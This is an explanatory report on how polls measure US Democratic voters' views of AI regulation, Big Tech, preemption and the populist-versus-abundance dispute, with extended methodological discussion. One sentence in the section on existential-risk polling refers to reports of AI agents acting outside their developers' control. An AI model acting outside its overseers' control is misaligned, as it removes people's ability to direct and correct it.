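# What polls show about Democratic voters, AI regulation and Big Tech

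## The Democratic dispute over AI and how to read the polls

US Democrats disagree about what their party should tell voters about artificial intelligence. Some want the party to campaign against the large technology companies that build AI and profit from it. Others want it to welcome the industry's investment, regulate lightly or narrowly, and avoid looking hostile to technology. The dispute became public in 2025 and continued through the 2026 midterm elections into the early positioning for the 2028 presidential race. Both sides cite polls, often of quite different kinds.

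### The populist and abundance positions

The populist position is that Democrats should campaign against concentrated corporate power, including Big Tech. (Big Tech means the largest technology companies, such as Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft; some pollsters add AI developers such as OpenAI.) This position comes from the old American anti-monopoly tradition, which holds that a company that dominates its market will gain power over the government that should regulate it. Populists therefore see safety rules for AI products as only part of the remedy, and they also target the companies' size, profits and ownership. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has long sought to break up Big Tech, and in May 2026 she proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, as Axios reported in *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent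 who sits with the Democrats, called in December 2025 for a halt to building data centers, the large computing facilities on which AI runs. Six months later he was drafting a bill to give the federal government half of each major AI firm, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

The abundance position takes its name from *Abundance*, a March 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. They argue that since the 1970s American liberals have worried more about stopping bad projects than about finishing good ones. In their account, zoning rules, environmental reviews and conditions on public spending now keep Democratic states from building enough homes, transit and clean energy. They say Democrats should remove obstacles to building and innovation.

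People have extended the abundance argument from housing to AI in two ways. The first concerns construction. Thompson has said he hopes AI's demand for electricity can be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform for clean energy." The quotation comes from a collection by the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group that opposes the abundance movement and picked its examples accordingly. The second concerns AI rules themselves. Kevin Frazier argued in *From Paralysis to Progress* that audits, reporting duties and new agencies, though each sensible alone, would together discourage developers, especially small startups. He wanted regulators to set measurable outcomes and Congress to set a national baseline that could override conflicting state laws. This is Frazier's own extension of the book, and he conceded that abundance had so far hardly entered the AI policy debate.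 Someone can accept everything Klein and Thompson say about housing and still want strict rules for AI.

There is also an electoral argument for the friendlier line. In *Inside Democrats' AI division* (Axios, 2026), a House Democratic staffer said that simply condemning data centers carried as much political risk as benefit, because it would make Democrats look as one-sided as Republicans. Some in the party also feared losing more of their support in Silicon Valley.

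Few politicians fit either camp exactly, and several have changed position. In late 2025 the governors of Pennsylvania and Michigan, Josh Shapiro and Gretchen Whitmer, were courting AI companies. Construction unions wanted the jobs, while the Teamsters demanded a human operator in every self-driving truck (Axios, *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*, 2025). By August 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had revoked tax breaks for data centers, and Shapiro's administration was attacking "irresponsible" ones. But when Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates about Sanders's newer call to stop developing AI itself, none embraced it (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Progressives also disagree with one another. Dean Jackson's *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (2026) describes some activists who want a "people's AI" outside Silicon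 Valley's control and others who generally oppose the industry.

### The fight over preemption

With preemption, the two sides had a specific bill to argue about. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) defines preemption as "the idea that Congress should override state-level laws with national-level standards." In the AI debate, the word also covers a federal law or order that stops states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws, whether or not a national standard replaces them. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the states were writing most of the rules. Populists saw preemption as taking those rules away at the industry's request, while people who reason as Frazier does saw it as replacing fifty procedures with one.

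The first attempt came in May 2025, when the House narrowly passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Senate Republicans then made federal broadband money depend on states' compliance. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the provision the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. The amendment to remove it had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, and the vote showed no split among Democrats. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the ban.

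The split among Democrats appeared during the second attempt to preempt state AI laws. In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI, as Andy Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, and Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members and formally opposed the move. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries took no position, saying on December 1 that the matter "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet." The advocacy group Demand Progress publicized his remark in *Poll* (2025), a press release for a survey it had commissioned. The next day the House Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's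 *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

A week later Jeffries announced a Democratic commission on AI, and populists took its membership as his real answer. Jeet Heer (2025) pointed out in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* that one of its leaders, Josh Gottheimer, owned more than $40 million in Microsoft stock. Eleven advocacy groups complained to Jeffries in January about the leaders' ties to Big Tech.

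The commission's later actions fit that reading badly. Trump had issued an executive order on December 11, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws. In June Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and a Republican colleague released a draft bill that paired federal AI rules with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. The commission rejected it the same day. One of the commission's leaders, Ted Lieu, had argued in January for a federal standard, so the disagreement was partly over which standard to adopt and what to concede for it. Jeffries's position also changed. He had been evasive in December 2025, but by September 2026 he was calling for action to "slow down the pace of development," as ABC News reported in *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026).

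This complicates polling because a question about "preemption" may refer to a ten-year ban with nothing in its place, a three-year pause in exchange for federal rules, or a permanent national standard. A voter could reasonably oppose the first and support the last.

### Who answers a poll

Pollsters begin by choosing a population. A sample of all adults includes many people who will not vote. Registered voters come closer to the electorate, and likely voters closer still, but nobody knows in advance who will turn out. Each firm has to guess from people's stated plans, their past voting or a statistical model, so two firms can identify different "likely voters" from the same interviews. A sample of adults is good enough for learning what Democrats in the country think, but likely voters are the better group for judging what might win an election, as long as the election is soon enough for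 firms to make a useful guess about turnout.

Pollsters differ on who counts as a Democrat. Many Americans call themselves independents but, when pressed by an interviewer, say they lean towards one party. Pollsters call these people leaners. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, a Pew Research Center analysis by Monica Anderson and William Bishop (2025), counts leaners as members of the party they lean to. Other pollsters count them as independents. Since most leaners vote much as party members do, a finding about "independents" may partly be a finding about Democrats and Republicans.

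How pollsters recruit respondents also matters. Pew uses a probability panel, which it recruits by drawing home addresses at random and inviting people there to take surveys regularly. Nearly every adult therefore has a chance of being selected. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who often join through a website or an advertisement and often receive small rewards. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people more than others, until the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, education and party. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster measures. People who fill in online surveys for rewards may be unusually comfortable with technology, which could bias a poll about AI if the pollster doesn't correct for it. Probability panels have a milder form of the same problem because many people decline the invitation.

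A commissioned poll is one paid for by an organization with a stake in the answer. Such polls can be useful, and reputable firms conduct many of them. But the client usually has a say in the questions and can decide which results to publish, so it helps to look for the full questionnaire and consider which questions an opponent would have included.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. About 95 out of 100 such samples will give a figure within the margin of error of the true one. For a share p among n people, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and it is largest when p is one half.

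In a hypothetical poll of 1,000 people, including 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans, the pollster's headline margin of error of about 3 points either way applies to the full sample. The margin for each party alone is 1.96 × √(0.25/350), or about 5.2 points. The gap between the parties is less certain than either figure, because chance can push one up and the other down. Its margin is √(5.2² + 5.2²), or about 7 points. If 54 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans favored some rule, a reporter could not conclude from this poll that Democrats favor it more. The parties might differ, but chance alone could have produced the 5-point gap.

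Those figures don't account for weighting, which makes a sample behave like a smaller one. If weighting reduces the effective sample by a third, the 5-point margin rises to just over 6 points and the 7-point margin to about 9. Small differences between the parties in a single poll may therefore be noise. Even without weighting, a pollster would need about 1,200 people from each party to get the margin on the gap down to 4 points. Several independent polls that find a small gap in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them.

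The formula also assumes random sampling. For an opt-in panel, the margin of error is valid only if weighting has corrected for the ways volunteers differ from the population being polled. No margin of error includes the error caused by a badly worded question.

### What the question asks

Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate support because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. The wording of the statement may also persuade respondents. In May 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters about a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed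 Ban*, 2025). No supporter of the ban would have described it that way. A fairer design offers two opposing statements, each in words its own side would accept, and asks which comes closer to the respondent's view. Pollsters can also read a statement to half the sample and its opposite to the other half. If majorities agree with both, the question has mostly measured people's tendency to agree.

Trade-off questions make respondents choose between two goods, such as AI safety and speed of development. They can reveal more than a plain question about regulation, since almost anyone will support safety when they don't have to give anything up for it. The results depend heavily on which options the pollster chooses. The same Common Sense Media survey asked respondents to choose between protecting children online and avoiding regulation for the sake of growth and innovation. A pollster working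 for the industry might have asked them to weigh small businesses' costs against paperwork.

A message test shows respondents campaign arguments and asks which they prefer or which would move their vote. In the best-known test of populism against abundance, conducted in 2025, the Democratic pollster Geoff Garin and the strategist Brian Fallon worked with the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative. They asked voters which was the bigger problem, a government that favors large corporations and billionaires or one that bureaucracy makes inefficient. People sympathetic to populism wrote both options, and Klein and Thompson might well have preferred to talk about homes that never get built. The questions that Common Dreams describes were also about the economy in general and did not mention AI, and the memo acknowledged that the choice of message "is not zero-sum." Sampling error is also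 larger for the lead of one message over another than for the support each receives. When 350 Democrats pick between two messages, the lead has a margin of error of about 10 points, because each person who switches changes it by two votes.

Questions about whether something would make a person "more likely" or "less likely" to support a candidate or a bill can mislead. Someone who already planned to vote against a candidate can truthfully report being less likely to support them, even though their vote hasn't changed. A better method is to show a message to a random half of the sample and then ask everyone the same question about their vote. The difference between the two halves' answers estimates the message's immediate effect.

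### Holding an opinion and voting on it

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A voter may want strict AI laws but choose a candidate entirely on grocery prices. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem in their own words or to rank a list. The two methods can produce different results because a list reminds people of issues they would not have raised. Party trust is a separate measure of which party voters say would handle an issue better. If voters care a great deal about AI but trust neither party on it, neither party has an obvious advantage to gain by talking about it.

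Election results have the advantage of recording real votes, but they cannot separate the effect of a candidate's position on AI from the effects of the candidate's party, opponent and other promises.

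## Independent surveys of concern about AI and trust in companies and government

Research centers, universities and news organizations have less reason than advocacy groups to want a particular answer about AI. Several have also asked the same question more than once, so readers can see what changed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025.

### Pew's survey of the public and AI experts

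McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared the views of 5,410 US adults from Pew's probability panel with those of 1,013 AI experts. To find experts, the researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and emailed those who lived in the United States. Nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of the AI profession, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, and the percentages for experts describe only those who replied.

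The public was more concerned about AI than the experts were. Among the public, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Only 11 percent of the public were more excited than concerned, compared with 47 percent of the experts. While 73 percent of the experts thought AI would improve how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, only 23 percent of the public agreed.

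Adults and experts were much closer on regulation. Pew asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. About six in ten adults and 56 percent of the experts chose "not far enough." Among adults, 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans chose it, according to *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same study. That 9-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each party supplied about 2,500 respondents, its margin of error would be about 3 points before weighting.

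The experts' answers weaken the argument that people want stricter rules only because they don't understand the technology. But experts' views varied by employer. Sixty percent of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

Pew published this study in April 2025, but it interviewed the public in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and finished interviewing experts before the November election. The study therefore doesn't describe opinion under Trump, though people often cite it as if it did. The Democrats who worried about lax regulation were thinking of a government that their own party led.

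### The parties trade places on trust

Pew repeated two of the study's questions in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults from the same panel, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the share with "not too much" or no confidence in each institution. Each party includes people who lean toward it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
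| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 54% | 70% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 65% | 53% |

In 2024 the share of Republicans who doubted the government was 16 points higher than the share of Democrats who did. By 2026 the Democratic share was 13 points higher. Because the parties moved in opposite directions, the share of all adults who doubted the government rose by only 5 points, and the share who doubted companies didn't change. In a Fox News poll, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had barely changed since 2023. The parties could have moved in opposite directions there too, leaving the total steady.

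Pew's question about concern and excitement goes back further. Anderson and Bishop report that 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2021, 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Republicans were initially more concerned than Democrats, but their figure fell 9 points after 2023, to 50 percent. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among all adults rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and was still at 52 percent in June 2026, but the trend differed by age. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56 to 47 percent.

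### AI or the president

The timing suggests that a good deal of the shift among Democrats was a response to the change of government rather than to AI itself. In March 2025, about two months after Trump took office, Pew asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop found that 56 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans did not. The wording differs from the 2024 question, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But Democrats had already replaced Republicans as the more distrustful party before the House passed its ten-year ban on state AI laws in May. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, though probably few voters had followed that.

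In the same March survey, a majority of Democrats (54 percent) trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36 percent trusted their own country to do so.

Still, partisanship can't easily explain everything. Democrats' concern about AI rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023, with a Democrat in the White House. Their confidence in companies also fell after 2024, even though the election didn't change who ran them. That decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because Trump has embraced the AI industry and some Democrats may now see its executives as his allies. Independents provide some further evidence. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that most independents shared Democrats' doubts about government policy on AI, while Republicans were divided.

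In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have handled eight issues better or worse than he had. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought she would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. So people judge AI policy partly by which politicians they like, but somewhat less than they do on older issues.

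Pew's two surveys can't show why Democrats lost confidence, because a Democrat who lost it over Trump's opposition to AI rules gives the same answer as one who distrusts everything he runs. Both parties' figures could also have moved without anyone reconsidering AI if some Republicans who distrusted the government left the party between 2024 and 2026. A pollster could learn more by asking a random half of a sample about "the federal government" and the other half about "the Trump administration." Repeating Pew's question under the next Democratic president would also help. If Democrats' confidence recovered before any new AI law passed, the earlier drop was probably about Trump.

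### Too little regulation, too much speed

Most Democrats say the government has done too little to regulate AI, even though they have low confidence in it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that asked the same panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans answered "too little." In June and July, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans did. The 22-point gap between the parties in summer is well beyond its margin of error of about 7.5 points after weighting.

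The apparent rise over those four months is less certain. The share of all adults answering "too little" went from 65 to 68 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. The change among the 1,241 people who answered both times was similar, and also not clearly different from zero. The survey could detect larger shifts, such as the rise in opposition to new data centers in respondents' own area from 49 to 61 percent over the same period, when most Republicans came to oppose them too.

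Annenberg's figures for independents depend on who is counted as independent. Its spring press release reported that 72 percent of independents answered "too little." The later document reports 61 percent for the same round of interviews because it also counts people who named no party as independents.

By October, 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 people from a nationally representative panel (Millman 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). These majorities are larger than those Annenberg found in July, but the difference is weak evidence that opinion hardened over the summer, because USC used a different panel and asked about data centers in the same survey.

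"Too little" is also a vague answer, since a voter who wants to break up Google and a voter who wants one national reporting rule for AI developers can both choose it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent of Democrats said the federal government should take the lead on regulation, 15 percent said the states should, and the rest weren't sure. Choosing the federal government doesn't necessarily mean supporting preemption, because a person can want Washington to lead without wanting it to stop the states from acting in the meantime.

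The parties differ on the speed of AI development by about as much as they do on regulation. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of all adults held that view. Only 8 percent of adults thought development was too slow. Gottfried and colleagues had found almost the same total in February, 63 percent, though Pew also let people answer "not sure" and 16 percent did.

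AP-NORC also asked what the government should prioritize. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, with little difference between the parties. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half of adults rated promoting innovation highly, and Labow reports similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. Many Democrats therefore want AI to slow down and also want the government to promote innovation. A Democrat making the abundance case could build on that, as long as the case did not depend on AI moving fast.

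In September 2026, after reports of AI agents acting outside their developers' control, 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thirty-eight percent were "very" concerned and 35 percent were "somewhat" concerned, though the second answer may reflect only mild worry, since the question asked about what "could potentially" happen. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Eighty-six percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, which is consistent with the responses to Gallup's question about safety and speed.

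YouGov, which polls an opt-in panel, found that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a September 2026 poll.

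### Big Tech and individual companies

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in them, including 45 percent who had none. In the USC survey, 71 percent did not trust big tech companies "at all" to act in society's interest, compared with 59 percent who said the same of the national government. Millman reports that even most Republicans distrusted the companies. USC asked about trust only in connection with data centers, for which the companies are seeking land and electricity from people's own communities, so its figures may overstate distrust of the same companies when it comes to their phones or search engines.

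In June 2026 Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Big Tech led by 52 to 47 percent, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. With a sample of that size, the margin of error on the lead is about 6 points, so the poll doesn't establish that more voters see Big Tech as the greater threat. But opinion has shifted greatly since 2019, when voters chose big government by 58 to 35 percent. Trump was president in both years, so a change of party in the White House cannot account for the shift.

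Republicans and independents split about evenly on the question, so Democrats must have supplied most of Big Tech's lead. The result helps the populist case, but voters who fear both had to pick one. A Democrat alarmed by Trump's use of federal power might name big government while also wanting a strong AI regulator.

Ratings of individual companies vary more. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gaps for Meta, Nvidia, X and TikTok also widened. John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, said the public had associated Big Tech with the left for a decade, and that nearly all the AI firms had since moved to the right.

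Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point and 15th place overall, while OpenAI came 68th. Anthropic had recently angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift limits on the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. However, the people who rated Anthropic were probably an unusual group. Harris asks people to rate only companies they know at least somewhat, and about 325 people rate each one (Axios, 2026). In Pew's February survey, just 6 percent of adults used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The result is therefore not enough to conclude that a company can win over both parties by standing up to the government.

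Harris also changed its scoring in 2026, dropping measures of innovation and values and adding one of relevance. Overall scores shifted by only 0.1 points on average, but scores within each party could have shifted more. The growth in OpenAI's gap is probably too large to be a result of the new formula, but smaller changes are less certain.

Some technology companies are popular. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) placed Samsung and Nvidia among the five most admired companies, and Samsung made the top ten among both Democrats and Republicans. Most voters distrust the label "Big Tech", but a candidate who attacks a particular company may face voters who like its products.

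### More use alongside distrust

While Democrats were losing confidence in AI companies, more Americans overall were using chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of adults used them in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, but in 2026 whether they "ever use" one. The older wording would include someone who had tried a chatbot once, so if anything it should have produced the higher number, and the growth is probably real.

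Other pollsters also saw use rise. In Fox News polls, the share of voters using AI every day rose from 11 percent in June 2025 to 18 percent in June 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 percent in the year to March 2026, according to TechSpot. Still, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described views of AI as souring. In Annenberg's panel, however, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent between spring and summer 2026, possibly in part because of summer holidays from school and work.

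People can find chatbots useful and still expect AI to do harm. In Pew's 2026 survey, 30 percent of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent thought chatbots hurt it. Yet 40 percent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected it to be good, and 71 percent thought it would make their personal information less secure. A worker may save an hour with a chatbot and still fear that her employer will eventually need fewer people. Some of the 38 percent of employed adults who used chatbots for tasks at work may also have had little choice.

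Breakdowns by use show that many AI users are also skeptics, which national totals alone couldn't show. In the USC survey, 73 percent of daily AI users said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 76 percent of people who never used it. In Annenberg's summer survey, the figures were 63 percent of heavy users and 71 percent of non-users. Most heavy users in that survey wanted more regulation even though they were much more hopeful than non-users about AI's effect on the country. Heavy users divided evenly between optimists and pessimists, while 54 percent of non-users were pessimists and 9 percent were optimists.

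Data centers are a partial exception. Fox News found that 54 percent of voters who used AI at least weekly favored having them built in their area, compared with 32 percent of all voters. A single survey can't show whether regular use makes people more favorable to data centers or people who already liked AI use it more.

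## Polls that put trade-offs, proposals and campaign arguments to voters

Respondents in most of the trend surveys could ask for more regulation without giving anything up. Other pollsters have tested how firm that support is by pairing regulation with a trade-off, or by presenting the opposing case before respondents answered.

### Safety, speed and China

In 2025 Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology, to survey US adults. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent thought the government should maintain its rules on data security and AI safety "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly." Nine percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats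 favored maintaining the rules, compared with 79 percent each of Republicans and independents.

RMG Research got a much closer result in March 2026. It asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or imposing strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader." In the full results from Napolitan News Service (2026), which paid for the poll, 43 percent named limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33 percent named strict regulation and 23 percent weren't sure. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 42 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans, according to Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026). The sample is too small for that gap to show that Republicans were keener on rules.

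Undecided respondents explain little of the difference between the two polls. Without them, 90 percent of Gallup's respondents chose rules, compared with 57 percent of RMG's. The wording probably explains most of the rest. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which sounds like leaving things as they are, and offered only an extreme alternative, while RMG asked about imposing strict rules. Gallup also told people what the rules would protect. RMG mentioned no harm that lax regulation might cause and linked the other option to a foreign rival's victory.

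The likeliest explanation for RMG's result is that its question named a cost of regulation but no benefit. The mention of China can't account for the whole gap. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). When the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The word "strict" doesn't always put people off either. In Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), 62 percent chose "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation," while 20 percent wanted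 fewer rules.

Competition with China still has some effect on opinion. In a 2024 survey by the conservative America's New Majority Project, the prospect of Chinese leadership softened support for limits on AI, though only a minority chose rapid development. Gallup found that 79 percent of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But pollsters can also use this rivalry to favor regulation. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for federal oversight of advanced AI, two-thirds of likely voters ranked keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries above accelerating innovation (*Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*).

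Some trade-off questions hardly involve a trade-off. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that in a May 2026 Fox News poll, 80 percent of voters, including 83 percent of Democrats, said AI regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. Few people would choose innovation over the public interest, and many who favor light regulation would argue that innovation serves the public interest.

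### Support for specific rules

In another June survey, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether the government should create a "formal review process" for the most advanced AI models before their wide release. Sixty-eight percent supported one, including 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 10 points after weighting.

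Trump had signed an order on June 2 asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for review, so Republicans could support a review process without seeming to oppose him. Democrats' support is more surprising. About three-quarters of them wanted the federal government to review AI models, though about as many told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI.

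The same survey asked people to choose between policies, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. That is stronger evidence than its finding that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, because few people would refuse such a safeguard.

Earlier in 2026 the institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both groups 81 percent preferred "regulatory guardrails," while only 8 percent of the House group and 6 percent of the Senate group preferred no regulation, according to AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026). The release says that voters of all parties agreed but gives no party percentages for this question. Because so few respondents preferred no regulation, the result doesn't show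 how much regulation swing voters would accept. The House sample also averaged fewer than 300 people per district, too few to show how the issue would affect any one race.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses a fairer design, briefing respondents on a proposal and showing them arguments for and against it before asking for their verdict. Experts from each side check that the briefing is balanced and that the arguments are the strongest available. In summer 2025 the program surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels about AI that makes decisions in areas such as health care, banking and hiring. One proposal would require such AI to pass a government test before anyone could use it.

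Between 59 and 69 percent found each opposing argument convincing, including that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 percent found each supporting argument convincing. In the end, 79 percent favored the test, including 81 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans, according to Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Overall support was 81 percent in 2024. Government audits of programs already in use had 78 percent support, and requiring companies to disclose how they trained their AI had 74 percent.

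People can therefore find an argument against AI rules convincing and still support the rules. If 59 percent of respondents found any one opposing argument convincing and 77 percent found any one supporting argument convincing, at least 36 percent must have found both convincing. Since only 21 percent declined to support the test, some people who accepted the industry's point about innovation must have supported it anyway. But the published results don't include respondents' views before the briefing, so they can't show how many people changed their minds.

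The briefing in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) also described the preventive approach as "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs," a comparison that probably helped the proposal. An abundance advocate might instead have compared it to the permits that delay new housing.

### Populism against abundance

In May 2025, Demand Progress, which campaigns to break up Big Tech, commissioned a poll through YouGov that directly compared the two Democratic positions. The 1,200 registered voters surveyed saw one argument labeled "abundance" and another labeled "populist."

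Common Dreams' *Economic Populism, Not Neoliberal Abundance, Is the Best Path to Defeating Trumpism* reproduces the abundance text, which called "bottlenecks" the big problem because they make it harder to build housing, energy and roads. It said these are often well-intended regulations that give people a voice or protect the environment, but that interest groups and community groups exploit them to slow projects down, which raises costs. The remedy was to "push back against these groups" so that government and the economy could work better for working and middle-class Americans. The populist text said the problem was that "big corporations have way too much power" over the economy and the government. The remedy was to hold those corporations accountable and reduce their power, according to the Miami Herald's *Do Americans prefer a populist agenda?*.

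Demand Progress' *Americans want Populism, Not So-Called "Abundance"* (2025) asked respondents how each of two arguments would affect their vote for a candidate who made it, and then which argument they agreed with more. The table gives the results.

| | More likely to back a populist candidate | More likely to back an abundance candidate | Agreed more with populism | Agreed more with abundance |
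| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All voters | 56% | 44% | 43% | 29% |
| Democrats | 73% | 33% | 59% | 17% |
| Independents | 55% | 41% | 44% | 28% |
| Republicans | 40% | 59% | 25% | 44% |

The poll also tested shorter messages without the labels. A candidate who would "get money out of politics, break up corporate monopolies, and fight corruption" attracted 82 percent of voters and put off 8 percent. One who would "reduce regulations that hold back the government and private sector from taking action" attracted about 47 percent and put off about 34 percent. A combined message attracted 72 percent and put off 14 percent.

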